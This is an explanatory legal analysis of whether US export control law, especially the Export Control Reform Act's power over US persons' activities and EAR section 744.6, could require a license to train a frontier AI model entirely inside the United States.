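# The Export Control Reform Act's power over US persons and AI training inside the United States

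## How US export controls work and why they are considered for AI training

Export controls are government rules that restrict what may leave a country, usually for reasons of national security or foreign policy. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), US controls can cover goods, services, technology, information and money. The main statute for commercial products with possible military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Department of Commerce carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces those regulations and grants licenses, which are government permissions for particular transactions or activities.

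Most of ECRA concerns things that cross a border. A smaller part lets the government control what Americans do when their activity relates to certain weapons or to foreign military, security or intelligence services. This part matters for AI because a company can train a model entirely inside the United States, where the rules on shipments cover very little.

### The agencies and the statute

BIS is one of several agencies that control US exports. According to its guide for exporters, *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, the State Department controls weapons and all defense services, and the Treasury runs embargoes and financial sanctions. The Department of Energy handles technology for producing special nuclear materials, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles nuclear materials and equipment. BIS mostly handles "dual-use" items, which have civilian applications as well as military,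 terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. An advanced computer chip is an example, since the same chip can train a chatbot or run a weapons simulation.

For most of the two decades before 2018, this system had no working statute. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, recounts how the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed and presidents kept the EAR in force through executive orders and an emergency declaration they renewed every year. ECRA became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act, and gave the EAR a permanent basis. In the firm's view, ECRA essentially codified what BIS had been doing since 1979. If so, it is not an obvious source of new power over domestic research, although Congress can choose words broader than the practice behind them.

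The statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, also mostly concerns other countries. It calls for restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security, but only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy. Some of its listed purposes are domestic, however, such as strengthening the American defense industrial base, and the policy expressly covers "specific activities of United States persons" as well as items.

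### Controlling an item and controlling an activity

ECRA defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's classification, the country it is going to, who will use it there and what for. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead with a transaction unless the regulations affirmatively require a license.

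Some item controls depend on how the item will be used. A company may need no license to sell an ordinary, unlisted pump abroad, but it does need one if it knows the buyer will use the pump to make chemical weapons. Although this rule depends on what the seller knows, it is still a control on items rather than conduct, because it applies only when the pump is exported, reexported or transferred.

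An activity control requires a license for what a person does, whether or not any controlled item moves. In the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, Congress directed the President to control both items and activities. One paragraph covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The next covers "the activities of United States persons, wherever located," when they relate to any of six subjects. Five of these concern weapons or nuclear projects, and the sixth concerns foreign military, security or intelligence services.

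BIS uses the activity power mainly by forbidding US persons to give unlicensed "support" to certain end uses and end users, either knowingly or after BIS has told them that they need a license. According to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, "support" broadly applies to activities that do not involve items subject to the EAR. For example, a New York bank that knowingly finances a missile project in a country on the relevant list may well need a license, even if the project spends the money on parts from a third country and no American product is exported, because BIS names financing as a kind of covered conduct.

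Item controls and activity controls can overlap. Applying an item control requires tracing where the item went and who received it, while applying an activity control requires showing what a US person was doing and how that related to one of the subjects Congress listed.

### Export, deemed export, reexport and in-country transfer

Four terms set the limits of ordinary item controls. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines three of them, and the fourth is a BIS term.

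- An *export* includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner, and also releasing to a foreign person who is inside the United States any technology or source code that relates to the item.
- A *deemed export* is that second kind of export, the release inside the United States, which BIS treats as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
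- A *reexport* includes sending an item from one foreign country to another, and also releasing technology or source code relating to it to a foreign person outside the United States.
- An *in-country transfer* is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

Each of these involves a foreign place or a foreign person. The "country" in "in-country transfer" is always a foreign one, so a company that moves chips between projects in Texas is not making an in-country transfer.

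Congress used the word "includes" rather than "means" in the definition of export, which arguably leaves BIS some room to add to it. BIS has done so in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, under which an export can also be a transfer of the registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft, even if the spacecraft stays where it is. But the new owner must be in another country or be a national of one, so even this addition keeps the foreign element. In the same rules, BIS explicitly excludes transferring technology or software to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person, and moving items between US states.

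The definitions of "US person" and "foreign person" overlap. A US person is a citizen or national, a company organized under US law, or any person in the United States. An individual is a foreign person unless they are a citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore a US person for the activity control and also a foreign person to whom her employer could make a deemed export. This overlap matters for AI companies because their research staff often come from abroad.

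### Training, and the case to be tested

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when its developer trains it. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialized chips, often for weeks or months, while software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

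Training produces a model's weights but does not give them to anyone else. A developer *releases* a model when it lets others have the weights, such as by posting them online for download. It gives *access* when customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A company can train a model and do neither, for example by using it only for its own research or deleting it.

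The domestic training case involves training alone. A company organized under US law trains a frontier model in a US data center, on chips it holds lawfully. The project's staff are all US persons, and none is also a foreign person, as the Canadian engineer is. The weights stay inside the company, nobody abroad receives them or has any access, and the company has no foreign customer for the model.

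Few real companies fit this description. Most large developers sell access worldwide, and BIS may have several ways to put pressure on that business. The case is useful because any legal power that covers it must cover training itself. The condition about the chips matters because one of BIS's general prohibitions forbids a person to use or store an exported item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A data center full of smuggled hardware would therefore raise legal problems unrelated to AI.

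### Why people look to existing law

People who think a training run could produce a dangerous model have a reason to want the government to be able to stop it before the weights exist, because finished weights can be stolen, leaked or misused. The natural way to create this power would be for Congress to pass a law. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that a full system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation, which they thought might be months or even years away. Until then, the government would have to use existing statutes.

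They surveyed those statutes, treating the licensing of a model's creation separately from the licensing of its spread. Their short answer on whether existing law could support a complete licensing system was "no". But an old statute might still be enough to halt one training run, which is a much smaller task than licensing an industry.

The alternatives to export controls considered here all have gaps. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the government collect information from companies, and the Biden administration relied on it to require reports about the training of powerful models. But collecting information about a training run does not stop it. The act also purports to let the President allocate materials and facilities for national defense. In theory, the government could use this power to steer chips away from a developer, but as of 2024 no president had used it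 since the end of the Cold War. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most sanctions, is broad but deals with transactions that involve a foreign country or national, and the emergency that triggers it must come at least in substantial part from abroad.

Compared with these, export law has practical advantages. BIS already has a licensing office and enforcement staff, and it can impose a new license requirement on a single company by letter, effective immediately, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. Bullock and colleagues rated the EAR as likely to see further use in AI oversight and thought BIS could, in theory, use them to license activities related to creating models. Commerce used other export provisions against the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026, so the interest is no longer purely academic.

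### Why an ordinary export license requirement misses the case

The company in the domestic training case is still partly within the EAR. BIS counts all items in the United States as "subject to the EAR", apart from exclusions such as published information and software, so the chips in the data center and any unpublished weights qualify. BIS warns that this status means only that the agency has jurisdiction, and that a license requirement exists only where another part of the regulations imposes one. The status alone therefore does not let BIS demand a license for using the chips to make the weights.

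For items, the export control rules that impose a license requirement nearly always apply only when there is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. None of these occurs in the domestic training case, because nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also lists sharing code between qualifying employees as an activity that is not an export.

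Putting the model on the Commerce Control List would not change this. BIS came close to testing this in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added controls on the weights of advanced models. The rule governs exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. It also covers some weights that developers produce abroad with advanced chips subject to the EAR. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule was still in the regulations a year later. Even with full enforcement, an American company could have trained a covered model in the United States and kept it there without a license. It would have needed one only to send the weights abroad or release them to a foreign person.

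In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, meant to stop users from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule treats remote use of a chip, as well as its shipment, as something that needs control. Like earlier controls, it concerns who gets American computing power abroad, and it does not target US developers working in their own US data centers.

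Under one item-related rule, BIS can restrict activity inside the United States by issuing a denial order, which takes away a person's export privileges. BIS notes that such orders can forbid some domestic transfers. But BIS issues them through its enforcement procedures, so it has little basis for using one against a developer that has broken no export rule.

The remaining power, over activities, does not depend on an item moving. Can the government use it to require a license for training a frontier model in the United States when nobody abroad receives anything?

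## What the statute lets the government control

The power to control US persons' activities comes from one sentence in section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under it, the President "shall control" activities "relating to specific" subjects on a list of six. The text therefore gives him a duty as well as a power, and the Secretary of Commerce performs it on his behalf. BIS has not treated the duty as strict. The list includes foreign maritime nuclear projects, but according to Akin Gump's *BIS Has New Authorities to Impose Controls over Activities of US Persons*, a client note from January 2023, BIS had still written no rule on US persons' support for such projects more than four years after ECRA passed. The firm knew of no reason for the gap.

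### "Activities"

ECRA's definitions section has fourteen entries, including "export," "item" and "technology," but it does not define "activities," which presumably has its ordinary and very broad meaning. Signing a loan and training a model are both activities in that sense. The layout of section 4812 supports this reading. Its first paragraph already covers the movement of items, so the second would add almost nothing if an activity had to involve moving one.

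Under the heading "Enhanced controls," section 4813 requires US persons to get a Commerce license to export the listed weapons, and also for "other activities that may support" their design, development, production or use, including installation and repair. Congress evidently meant to cover a good deal of technical work that involves no export. The word "activities" therefore doesn't exclude a training run in Texas, and any limit has to come from the rest of the sentence or the surrounding statute.

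### "United States persons"

ECRA defines "US person" broadly in section 4801 of the U.S. Code. The term covers citizens, nationals and a protected group that Congress borrowed from immigration law, which includes permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. It also covers "any person in the United States," and under ECRA a "person" can be a human being, a company or a government agency.

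Most foreign nationals on work visas therefore keep the status only while they are in the country. If the Canadian engineer in San Francisco moves home to Toronto and continues the same work, she stops being a US person. Akin Gump points out, though, that the US-person rules also affect foreigners abroad who act on behalf of a US person. An American colleague who moves to Toronto with her remains a US person, whoever employs him.

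An AI company therefore cannot escape the activity control by staffing a project in Texas with foreigners, and a foreign company cannot escape it by running the project through its own US office. A subsidiary that an American company incorporates and runs abroad is outside the definition of a US person. ECRA's separate anti-boycott rules do cover foreign subsidiaries that an American parent controls, so Congress left them out of this definition on purpose. Akin Gump noted in 2018 that the definition in the original bill would have accidentally extended the regulations much further abroad, and that Congress fixed this before passing the act.

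### "Wherever located"

The phrase "wherever located" mainly lets BIS regulate Americans overseas. Courts ordinarily presume that a US statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and this phrase is a clear indication. For example, the statute covers an American missile engineer who takes a job abroad and uses no American parts.

"Wherever" makes no exception for the United States, so the phrase also covers an engineer in Texas. But it describes only where the engineer is. Most of the dispute over ECRA's domestic reach is about whose missile she is working on, which is a separate question.

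### The six subjects

ECRA does not define any of the six entries on the list. In ordinary terms they are:

- *Nuclear explosive devices*, meaning bombs and warheads rather than reactors.
- *Missiles*.
- *Chemical or biological weapons*.
- *Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors*. A precursor is an ingredient from which someone could make a chemical weapon, and a whole plant is a complete factory for producing it.
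- *Foreign maritime nuclear projects*, such as a reactor for another country's submarine.
- *Foreign military, security, or intelligence services*. This is the only entry that names a kind of organization rather than a weapon or a project.

The list omits radiological weapons and conventional weapons other than missiles. ECRA elsewhere defines "weapons of mass destruction" to include radiological weapons, but the list does not use that term. No entry covers attacks on critical infrastructure, although the policy statement mentions them as a reason for controls. If a model's main danger were that it could help hackers shut down a power grid, that danger would not bring it under the weapons entries, and BIS would have to show a link to a foreign service. AI is not on the list either, although members of Congress have proposed adding it.

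BIS probably cannot add a subject by itself. Section 4813 ends its list of powers by letting Commerce take any other action that is necessary to carry out the act and that no law prohibits. Akin Gump thought BIS could arguably have used this clause to regulate support for foreign militaries and police before Congress expressly allowed it. That reading seems generous to BIS. If the clause let the agency add subjects at will, the list of subjects would hardly limit anything, and members of Congress would not have needed to spend years trying to change two words of it.

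### Where the power came from

The government began regulating Americans' part in weapons projects well before ECRA, largely through emergency powers. In *Executive Order 12735*, President George H. W. Bush (1990) declared a national emergency over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and told Commerce to prohibit exports of goods, technology or services that would "assist a foreign country" in acquiring such weapons.

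A month later, on December 13, 1990, the administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House promised civil and criminal penalties for US citizens who knowingly took part in activities that promoted the spread of missile technology and chemical weapons. Similar penalties already applied to nuclear and biological weapons.

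*Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (Bush, 1991) describes three rules that Commerce published in March 1991 to carry out the initiative. One raised the number of chemical precursors under near-worldwide control from 11 to 50, and another required licenses for certain dual-use equipment going to 28 destinations. The third, then still a proposal, contained the activity control. It would require a license from US persons who knowingly helped a chemical weapons, biological weapons or missile project. It would also require one from US persons who took part in designing, building or exporting whole chemical plants that make precursors, and this provision is the source of the fourth entry on ECRA's list.

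In 1990 Congress required sanctions on American and foreign persons who traded in missile technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*. In a December 1991 provision, now in the foreign relations title of the U.S. Code, Congress told the President to use existing export statutes to control goods and technology that would help "the government of any foreign country" get chemical or biological weapons. Both measures dealt with trade, and the broader control on what Americans did still relied on presidential orders.

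In *Executive Order 12868*, President Bill Clinton (1993) directed Commerce to continue regulating US persons to keep them out of activities that could contribute to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. He cited both the emergency powers act and the Export Administration Act of 1979. A wider order the next year, *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Clinton, 1994), repeated the direction. Its clause on exports concerned help to "a foreign country," while its clause on the activities of US persons did not mention foreign countries. The difference in wording that people now notice in ECRA therefore has a precedent more than twenty years older.

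In 2018 Congress put the power into a permanent statute. In a 2023 note, Akin Gump describes the first four entries in the statute's list as preserving the status quo and the last two, which include maritime nuclear projects, as additions. The firm's 2018 note had treated those projects as long covered by the US-person rules. The later account is probably right, since the firm matched each of the first four entries to its own paragraph of the EAR and found none for maritime projects.

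### How the last entry grew

The bill that became ECRA listed "intelligence services," but someone added the word "military" before it passed. Akin Gump could not find out how or why. The act as passed, which an older edition of the U.S. Code preserves, therefore covered only "foreign military intelligence services." BIS could regulate Americans who worked for those services, but not for a civilian spy agency or a secret police force.

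In 2019, Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates had hired more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives to hack dissidents, journalists and Americans. Representative Tom Malinowski and Senator Ron Wyden wanted to close this gap so that the President could stop that kind of work. A press release from Malinowski's office, *Congress Passes Representative Malinowski’s Provision* (2022), lists four earlier attempts to attach their amendment to a bill, three of them involving annual defense authorization acts. The amendment became law on December 23, 2022, as section 5589(b) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. It inserted "security, or" before "intelligence," with the necessary commas. Akin Gump counted two new words in a 4,408-page bill and found no substantive discussion of them in congressional hearings, summaries or statements.

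The commas make "military," which had been an adjective narrowing "intelligence services," a separate kind of service. The entry now covers foreign armed forces in general, along with security services and civilian intelligence. The sponsors talked almost entirely about surveillance and repression, so the extension to whole armies rests on the text, with little support from their statements. Akin Gump thought BIS might, among other rules, control Americans' help with less sensitive, foreign-made military equipment.

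"Foreign" still applies to the whole phrase. The entry does not cover a developer's work for the US Army or the CIA, or work that isn't for any service.

### Do the weapons entries need a foreign element?

Suppose a chemist in Ohio designs a nerve agent for an American extremist group, using American materials and money. He is committing serious crimes, but would he also need a license from BIS? If ECRA's weapons entries cover him, they could in principle also cover a company that trains a model in Texas and gives it to nobody abroad, if the training were closely enough related to a weapon. If the entries require something foreign, such as another government's weapons program or a foreign buyer, they cover neither him nor the company.

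The argument for covering him starts with the wording of the list. Congress attached "foreign" to maritime nuclear projects and to military, security or intelligence services, but not to the other four entries. Courts usually presume that such differences are intentional. This one looks deliberate, because the weapons list in section 4813 also uses "foreign" only in the maritime entry. Congress also knew how to require a foreign element explicitly, as it had for chemical and biological weapons in 1991. And if every entry already required a foreign element because ECRA is an export statute, Congress had no need to write "foreign" in the last two.

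The definition of a US person and the phrase "wherever located" support this argument less than they seem to. They show that Congress expected to regulate people who never leave the country, but that is consistent with either reading. Under both, ECRA would cover a chemist in Ohio who advises a foreign nerve gas plant by phone.

Cremean gives the broad reading some general support. She writes that policymakers drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively. But she connects that breadth with new technologies and competition with China, which is a foreign concern.

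The history of the list weakens the argument from wording. Congress carried over the first four entries and added the last two. People who add entries to an old list often do not check that the wording matches. Congress also had a reason to write "foreign" in the new entries. Without that word, the fifth would have covered work on the US Navy's nuclear submarines, and the sixth would have ordered the President to regulate Americans who work for the CIA. This explains the difference only in part, because the United States also has warheads and missiles, and nothing in the wording of the old entries excludes them.

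But that omission is a bigger problem for the broad reading than for the narrow one. If "missiles" means any country's missiles, including those of the United States, the President must control the work of every American who builds them for the US Army. Under section 4813 those Americans would need a Commerce license, and Commerce must refuse a license for any activity that would make a material contribution to a listed weapon. Read literally, the statute would require BIS to stop Americans from making listed weapons for the US military.

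Defenders of the broad reading can answer that the license requirement in section 4813 has an exception for whatever another federal department's statutes or regulations authorize, which would presumably protect work for the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. But the exception might not protect a start-up that designs a missile with its own money before it has a government customer. Unless another agency's rules happened to authorize the work, BIS would have to deny the company a license. It is hard to believe that Congress wanted this. The exception makes more sense as a way to divide the licensing of foreign-related work between BIS and agencies such as the State Department.

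This objection is weaker for chemical and biological weapons. The United States has renounced both by treaty, so a domestic license rule would not disrupt any lawful weapons program. But the entries for missiles and chemical weapons follow the same introductory words, so it would be strange to read an unwritten foreign element into the first and not the second.

The next difficulty is that Congress tied the power to the Act's policy statement, whereas policy statements in US laws often have little legal effect. Section 4812 opens by directing the President to act "in order to carry out" the policy in section 4811, and the last paragraph of section 4811 in the U.S. Code allows use of the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed before it. The first objective is to use export controls only as far as necessary to restrict certain exports, and a license requirement for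 a training run that exports nothing does not restrict an export.

The objective that mentions US persons starts with controlling the "release of items" for use in weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programs that could pose a threat, and a few other activities. In ECRA's definitions and the rest of its policy statement, "release" means giving technology or source code to a foreign person. In the domestic training case, the company does not release anything to anyone.

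Neither passage can work as a strict test, though. An American who helps a foreign missile project from a third country, using only foreign parts, also exports nothing from the United States, and hers is the standard case for the activity power. The word "all" cannot be literal, because one objective is to help US forces work with those of NATO allies, and a rule about nerve gas does not serve that objective. Some of the objectives are also domestic or have no stated location, such as preserving American military superiority and preventing acts of terrorism. Defenders of the broad reading can reasonably rely on these objectives, and the chemist in Ohio is a good example of why someone might want to.

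Even so, the statement as a whole is about keeping dangerous things from foreigners. It also requires the government to keep checking that controls do not damage US leadership in science and technology. Congress wrote that requirement with competitiveness in world markets in mind, but requiring a license for research inside the United States would damage that leadership more directly than most export rules do.

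The act's title deserves only a little weight. The Export Control Reform Act and its main part, the Export Controls Act of 2018, both have "export" in their titles. But the activity power was always meant to cover some conduct that is not an export, so we can't use the word to determine how much of that conduct the power covers.

The history of the controls matters more. The presidential orders behind the old controls rested in part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with transactions that have a foreign side. Akin Gump describes the US-person rules that BIS developed as generally concerning weapons work in specific countries. The word "proliferation," meaning spread, recurs in the orders. Clinton's clause on US persons did not mention foreign countries, but it directed Commerce to "continue" its existing activities, which had grown out of an effort to stop other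 countries from getting these weapons.

If Congress had meant the US-person authority to cover purely domestic weapons work, commentators would probably have noticed. Akin Gump wrote in 2018 that ECRA had "slightly expanded" that authority, and was referring only to foreign military intelligence. Four years later, Rep. Tom Malinowski's office called the two-word amendment on foreign services the largest expansion of presidential export control authority in several years. Press releases exaggerate, but this claim would be very strange if the original act had given BIS authority over Americans' weapons-related work at home. Neither of Akin Gump's notes mentions a committee statement explaining why only some of the entries have the word "foreign."

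The reading that requires a foreign element is therefore clearly stronger, by perhaps three to one. To adopt the broad reading, a court would have to infer a large domestic power from the absence of an adjective. The broad reading still has a real chance because its main argument comes from the operative words, and some judges give those words much more weight than purpose or history.

BIS might do better to accept that ECRA requires a foreign element than to defend the broad reading. If "proliferation" is what connects the weapons entries to the policy, BIS could argue that a risk of weapons spreading abroad is enough, even before anyone can identify a recipient. On that view, the chemist in Ohio would still fall outside ECRA if his nerve agent was never likely to leave the country. A company training a model that could teach people to make nerve agents would find it harder to argue that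 it falls outside, because thieves could copy the model's weights and take them abroad.

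## What the regulation forbids: support, knowledge and notices from Commerce

ECRA requires the government to control what US persons do, but the rule for companies and engineers to follow is section 744.6 of the EAR. Whatever the statute might allow, this power over activities stops a training run today only if section 744.6, or a notice BIS issues under it, requires a license.

Under the current version of *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), no US person may "support" any of five end uses or end users without a license from BIS. Most of the difficulty is in determining what counts as "support" and what a person has to know.

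BIS rewrote section 744.6 in January 2021 and amended it on nine further dates up to January 2025. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists the rule's main changes, and none of them affects section 744.6.

### Where the weapon or the foreign service has to be

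Each of the five entries has its own geographic limit. Three of them differ from the 2011 printed version of BIS's *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons*.

| End use or end user | Countries covered now | Countries covered in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Every country except those on an exempt list | Countries on BIS's list of nuclear concerns, and only for exports and similar transfers |
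| Missiles | Countries on BIS's list of missile concerns, and countries under a unilateral US embargo, such as Cuba | Countries on the list of missile concerns |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Any country or destination worldwide | The same |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | Every country outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their chemical and biological export controls | The same |
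| Military-intelligence end uses and end users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries that the US embargoes or designates as supporters of terrorism | None |

There is still no entry for foreign maritime nuclear projects, and none for AI.

BIS defines "missiles" as rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. The definition includes space launch vehicles as well as weapons.

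In the domestic training case nobody abroad receives anything, so these entries matter only if something inside the United States could satisfy them. The missile and military-intelligence entries apply to named or listed foreign countries, so nothing inside the United States could satisfy those. A precursor plant in Ohio presumably falls outside the fourth entry too, because the United States belongs to the Australia Group.

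The nuclear entry is odder, because it covers every country that is not on the exempt list, and that list omits the United States. BIS borrowed the list from a rule for exporters, which only needed to name foreign countries. Read literally, the entry might therefore cover work on American warheads, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

The remaining category is chemical and biological weapons. Since at least 2011, the rule has covered making them "in or by any country or destination worldwide". The United States is a country, so on an ordinary reading the chemist in Ohio with his nerve agent is supporting the making of a chemical weapon "in" one. This phrase is the regulation's strongest textual support for covering purely domestic conduct.

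There are reasons to doubt that BIS meant the phrase this way. "Destination" refers to a place where goods go. BIS also describes these controls as relating to the "proliferation" of weapons in the part of the EAR that sets out which activities it has jurisdiction over. And a regulation cannot go further than its statute, so if ECRA's weapons entries require a foreign element, this regulation does too, however BIS worded it.

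A neighboring rule on missile exports is weak evidence that BIS takes "anywhere" to include the United States. In that rule, BIS wrote "anywhere in the world" and then exempted the nuclear delivery programs of NATO's nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France. Exempting American programs might suggest that BIS thought the phrase would otherwise cover them. But BIS needed the exemption for Britain and France in any case, and naming the three countries as a group was a natural way to write it.

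The section also does not apply to an activity that another federal department already licenses or generally prohibits. BIS gives the rules of the Energy, State and Treasury departments as examples. This excludes much missile work from the section, since helping foreigners with a missile is often a defense service under the State Department's rules.

It probably does not take the chemist outside the section. Federal criminal law forbids what he is doing, but BIS's examples are all regulatory programs. BIS also warns that its licenses do not excuse anyone from criminal statutes, which would be unnecessary if the section already excluded every crime.

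### Stages of work on a weapon

For the weapons entries, the regulation covers design, development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The 2011 text had the word "use" in place of the last six.

BIS rewrote the section in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) so that any one of those six activities is enough, and it explained the change in the same rule. The EAR define "use" as the six activities joined by "and," so a project previously had to involve all of them to count as "use." An American who only repaired a foreign missile could argue that the old section did not apply to him.

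BIS also dropped "stockpiling" from the chemical and biological entry in section 744.6, although it kept the word in the matching rule on exports. BIS gave no reason, and the omission looks like an oversight.

### What counts as support

BIS defines "support" as any of the following:

- *Shipping or transmitting* an item from one foreign country to another, knowing that a listed end use or end user will get the benefit of it.
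- *Transferring* an item within a foreign country with the same knowledge.
- *Facilitating* such a shipment or transfer.
- *Performing "any contract, service, or employment"* that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a listed end use or end user.

The clauses on shipping, transferring and facilitating do not apply to the domestic training case, because they all require something to move abroad and nothing does. They also cover only items that are *not* subject to the EAR, such as a German machine tool with no American content, because the ordinary item controls cover the rest. Nearly everything in a US data center is subject to the EAR.

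The clause on contracts, services and employment is different because it doesn't require anything to move. BIS added a list of examples, including buying, storing, using, selling, servicing and financing, and made clear that the list is not complete. BIS took these verbs from a list of unlawful acts in ECRA, which is probably why they sound more like dealings in goods than research.

An engineer who trains a model for a salary is plainly performing her employment. It is less obvious that her company is performing a contract, service or employment, since a developer that trains its own model on its own chips for its own use is not providing a service to anybody.

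BIS could answer, probably successfully, that a company acts through its employees, that it performs contracts with its suppliers of data and electricity, and that "using" equipment is on the list of examples. An amateur who trains a model alone and unpaid might escape the clause, but frontier models need large paid teams.

In 2011 the equivalent clause appeared under the heading "Other activities unrelated to exports." It covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear devices. Someone arguing for a broad domestic power could cite this heading in support, since training AI inside the United States is unrelated to exports.

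But the heading described the American's work, not the weapon. It covered both the missile provision and the chemical and biological one, and the missile provision applied only to listed foreign countries. An American who took a job at a foreign missile factory was doing something "unrelated to exports" in BIS's sense, because he shipped nothing. The heading shows that BIS could regulate his job there, but not that it could regulate the same job at an American factory.

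### From "will directly assist" to "may assist or benefit"

Under the 2011 text, a US person needed a license for work that he knew "will directly assist" a listed project. BIS published the present wording on January 15, 2021, and it took effect on March 16. It broadened the clause by changing "will" to "may," removing "directly," and covering work that may benefit a project without assisting it.

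An American cook in the staff canteen of a foreign missile factory, for example, doesn't directly assist in producing missiles, so in 2011 he had little legal risk. Today his job is at least arguably employment that benefits their production.

BIS's stated reason was that ECRA lets it control activities that "may support" the listed weapons. But in the introduction to the 2021 rule, BIS describes the new test as whether the work "will support" a listed end use. It uses the same words in General Prohibition Seven, which summarizes the activity control elsewhere in the EAR. Only the definition in section 744.6 uses "may assist or benefit."

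The definition is more specific and closer to the statute, so BIS would probably win a dispute over a license. A criminal defendant would have a better argument for holding the government to "will."

BIS estimated that the whole 2021 rule, including new controls on exports to military intelligence, would produce at most 40 extra license applications a year. It would not have estimated so few if it had expected to license American research in general. The estimate is weaker evidence that BIS did not expect to license frontier training, because so few companies do it that licensing all of them might not add 40 applications either.

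The general prohibition on support has no exemption for published information or the results of fundamental research. BIS exempts both in its 2022 notice on Chinese chip factories, which is now part of section 744.6. Under the general prohibition, a developer could not defend itself simply by saying that its work was basic science, although it could still argue that basic science is not support for a weapon.

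### Knowledge

The word "know" limits the services clause most, though BIS defines it more broadly than people use it in conversation. A person has knowledge of a circumstance if she is sure of it or substantially certain that it will happen, or if she is aware of a "high probability" that it exists or will exist. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that she consciously disregarded facts she knew or willfully avoided learning the facts.

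Suppose a bookkeeper in Chicago does the payroll for an engineering firm in a country on the missile list. The firm tells her that it makes irrigation pumps, and nothing in the files suggests otherwise. She does not need a license, even if the firm is secretly building long-range missiles, because she doesn't know about them. If she hears a rumor about rockets and thinks there is perhaps one chance in ten that it is true, that is not enough to count as knowledge.

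Then the firm sends her a spreadsheet that lists job titles such as "warhead integration" and "flight test," and payments from the defense ministry. She is now aware of a high probability that the firm has a missile project, which counts as knowledge even though nobody has told her so. Payroll work may benefit the project, so she has to stop or apply for a license. She can't solve the problem by asking the firm to delete the job titles from the next spreadsheet, because that would be willful avoidance.

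The regulation does not set a percentage for "high probability." In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed to replace the phrase with "more likely than not" and to add a test of what a reasonable person would have known. More than twenty years later, the definition still says "high probability." A developer who thinks a bad outcome is possible, or even fairly likely, therefore does not necessarily know about it. But awareness of a high probability is enough, and Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, describes it as an equal alternative to actual knowledge.

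It is harder to say what a person has to know, because the clause combines "know" with "may." On one reading, it is enough to know that the work *might* help with a listed weapon, whether or not any such project exists. On the other, the person has to know that a listed project exists, and "may" covers only the uncertainty about whether the work will help it. Both readings give the same result in the bookkeeper's case, since by the end she knows about the missiles and only her own contribution is in doubt.

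The looser reading can't be right, because it would require a chemistry teacher to get a license from BIS to teach. She knows for certain that her lessons may help some student, somewhere, to make a poison gas. Anyone who sells laboratory glassware or writes a textbook would need a license too.

The text also fits the stricter reading better. The work has to help one of the "end uses or end users described," and BIS describes the chemical weapons end use as the actual design, production and so on of weapons in some country. The possibility that someone will start designing a chemical weapon is not yet an end use.

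The choice between these readings matters a great deal for AI. A frontier developer may know from testing that its model could help a person make a chemical weapon, but it will usually not know of anyone who is making one.

### "Is informed" notices

BIS can send US persons an "is informed" notice to tell them that a particular activity needs a license. General Prohibition Seven applies to support that a person knows about or that BIS has informed them of, so the notice takes the place of the person's own knowledge. A company that receives a notice needs the license even if it disagrees with BIS about the risk.

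BIS can give notice by informing people individually, by amending the EAR or, since 2021, by publishing a separate notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Any US person can receive an individual notice, so in an AI case BIS could write to the developer, the company that runs the data center, or a single engineer. For the chip factory controls of October 2022, BIS used an amendment, which bound everyone at once.

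An individual notice has to come from BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or someone acting at that official's direction. It can begin with a telephone call, but BIS must then send a signed written notice within two working days. The regulation does not give the recipient a hearing beforehand.

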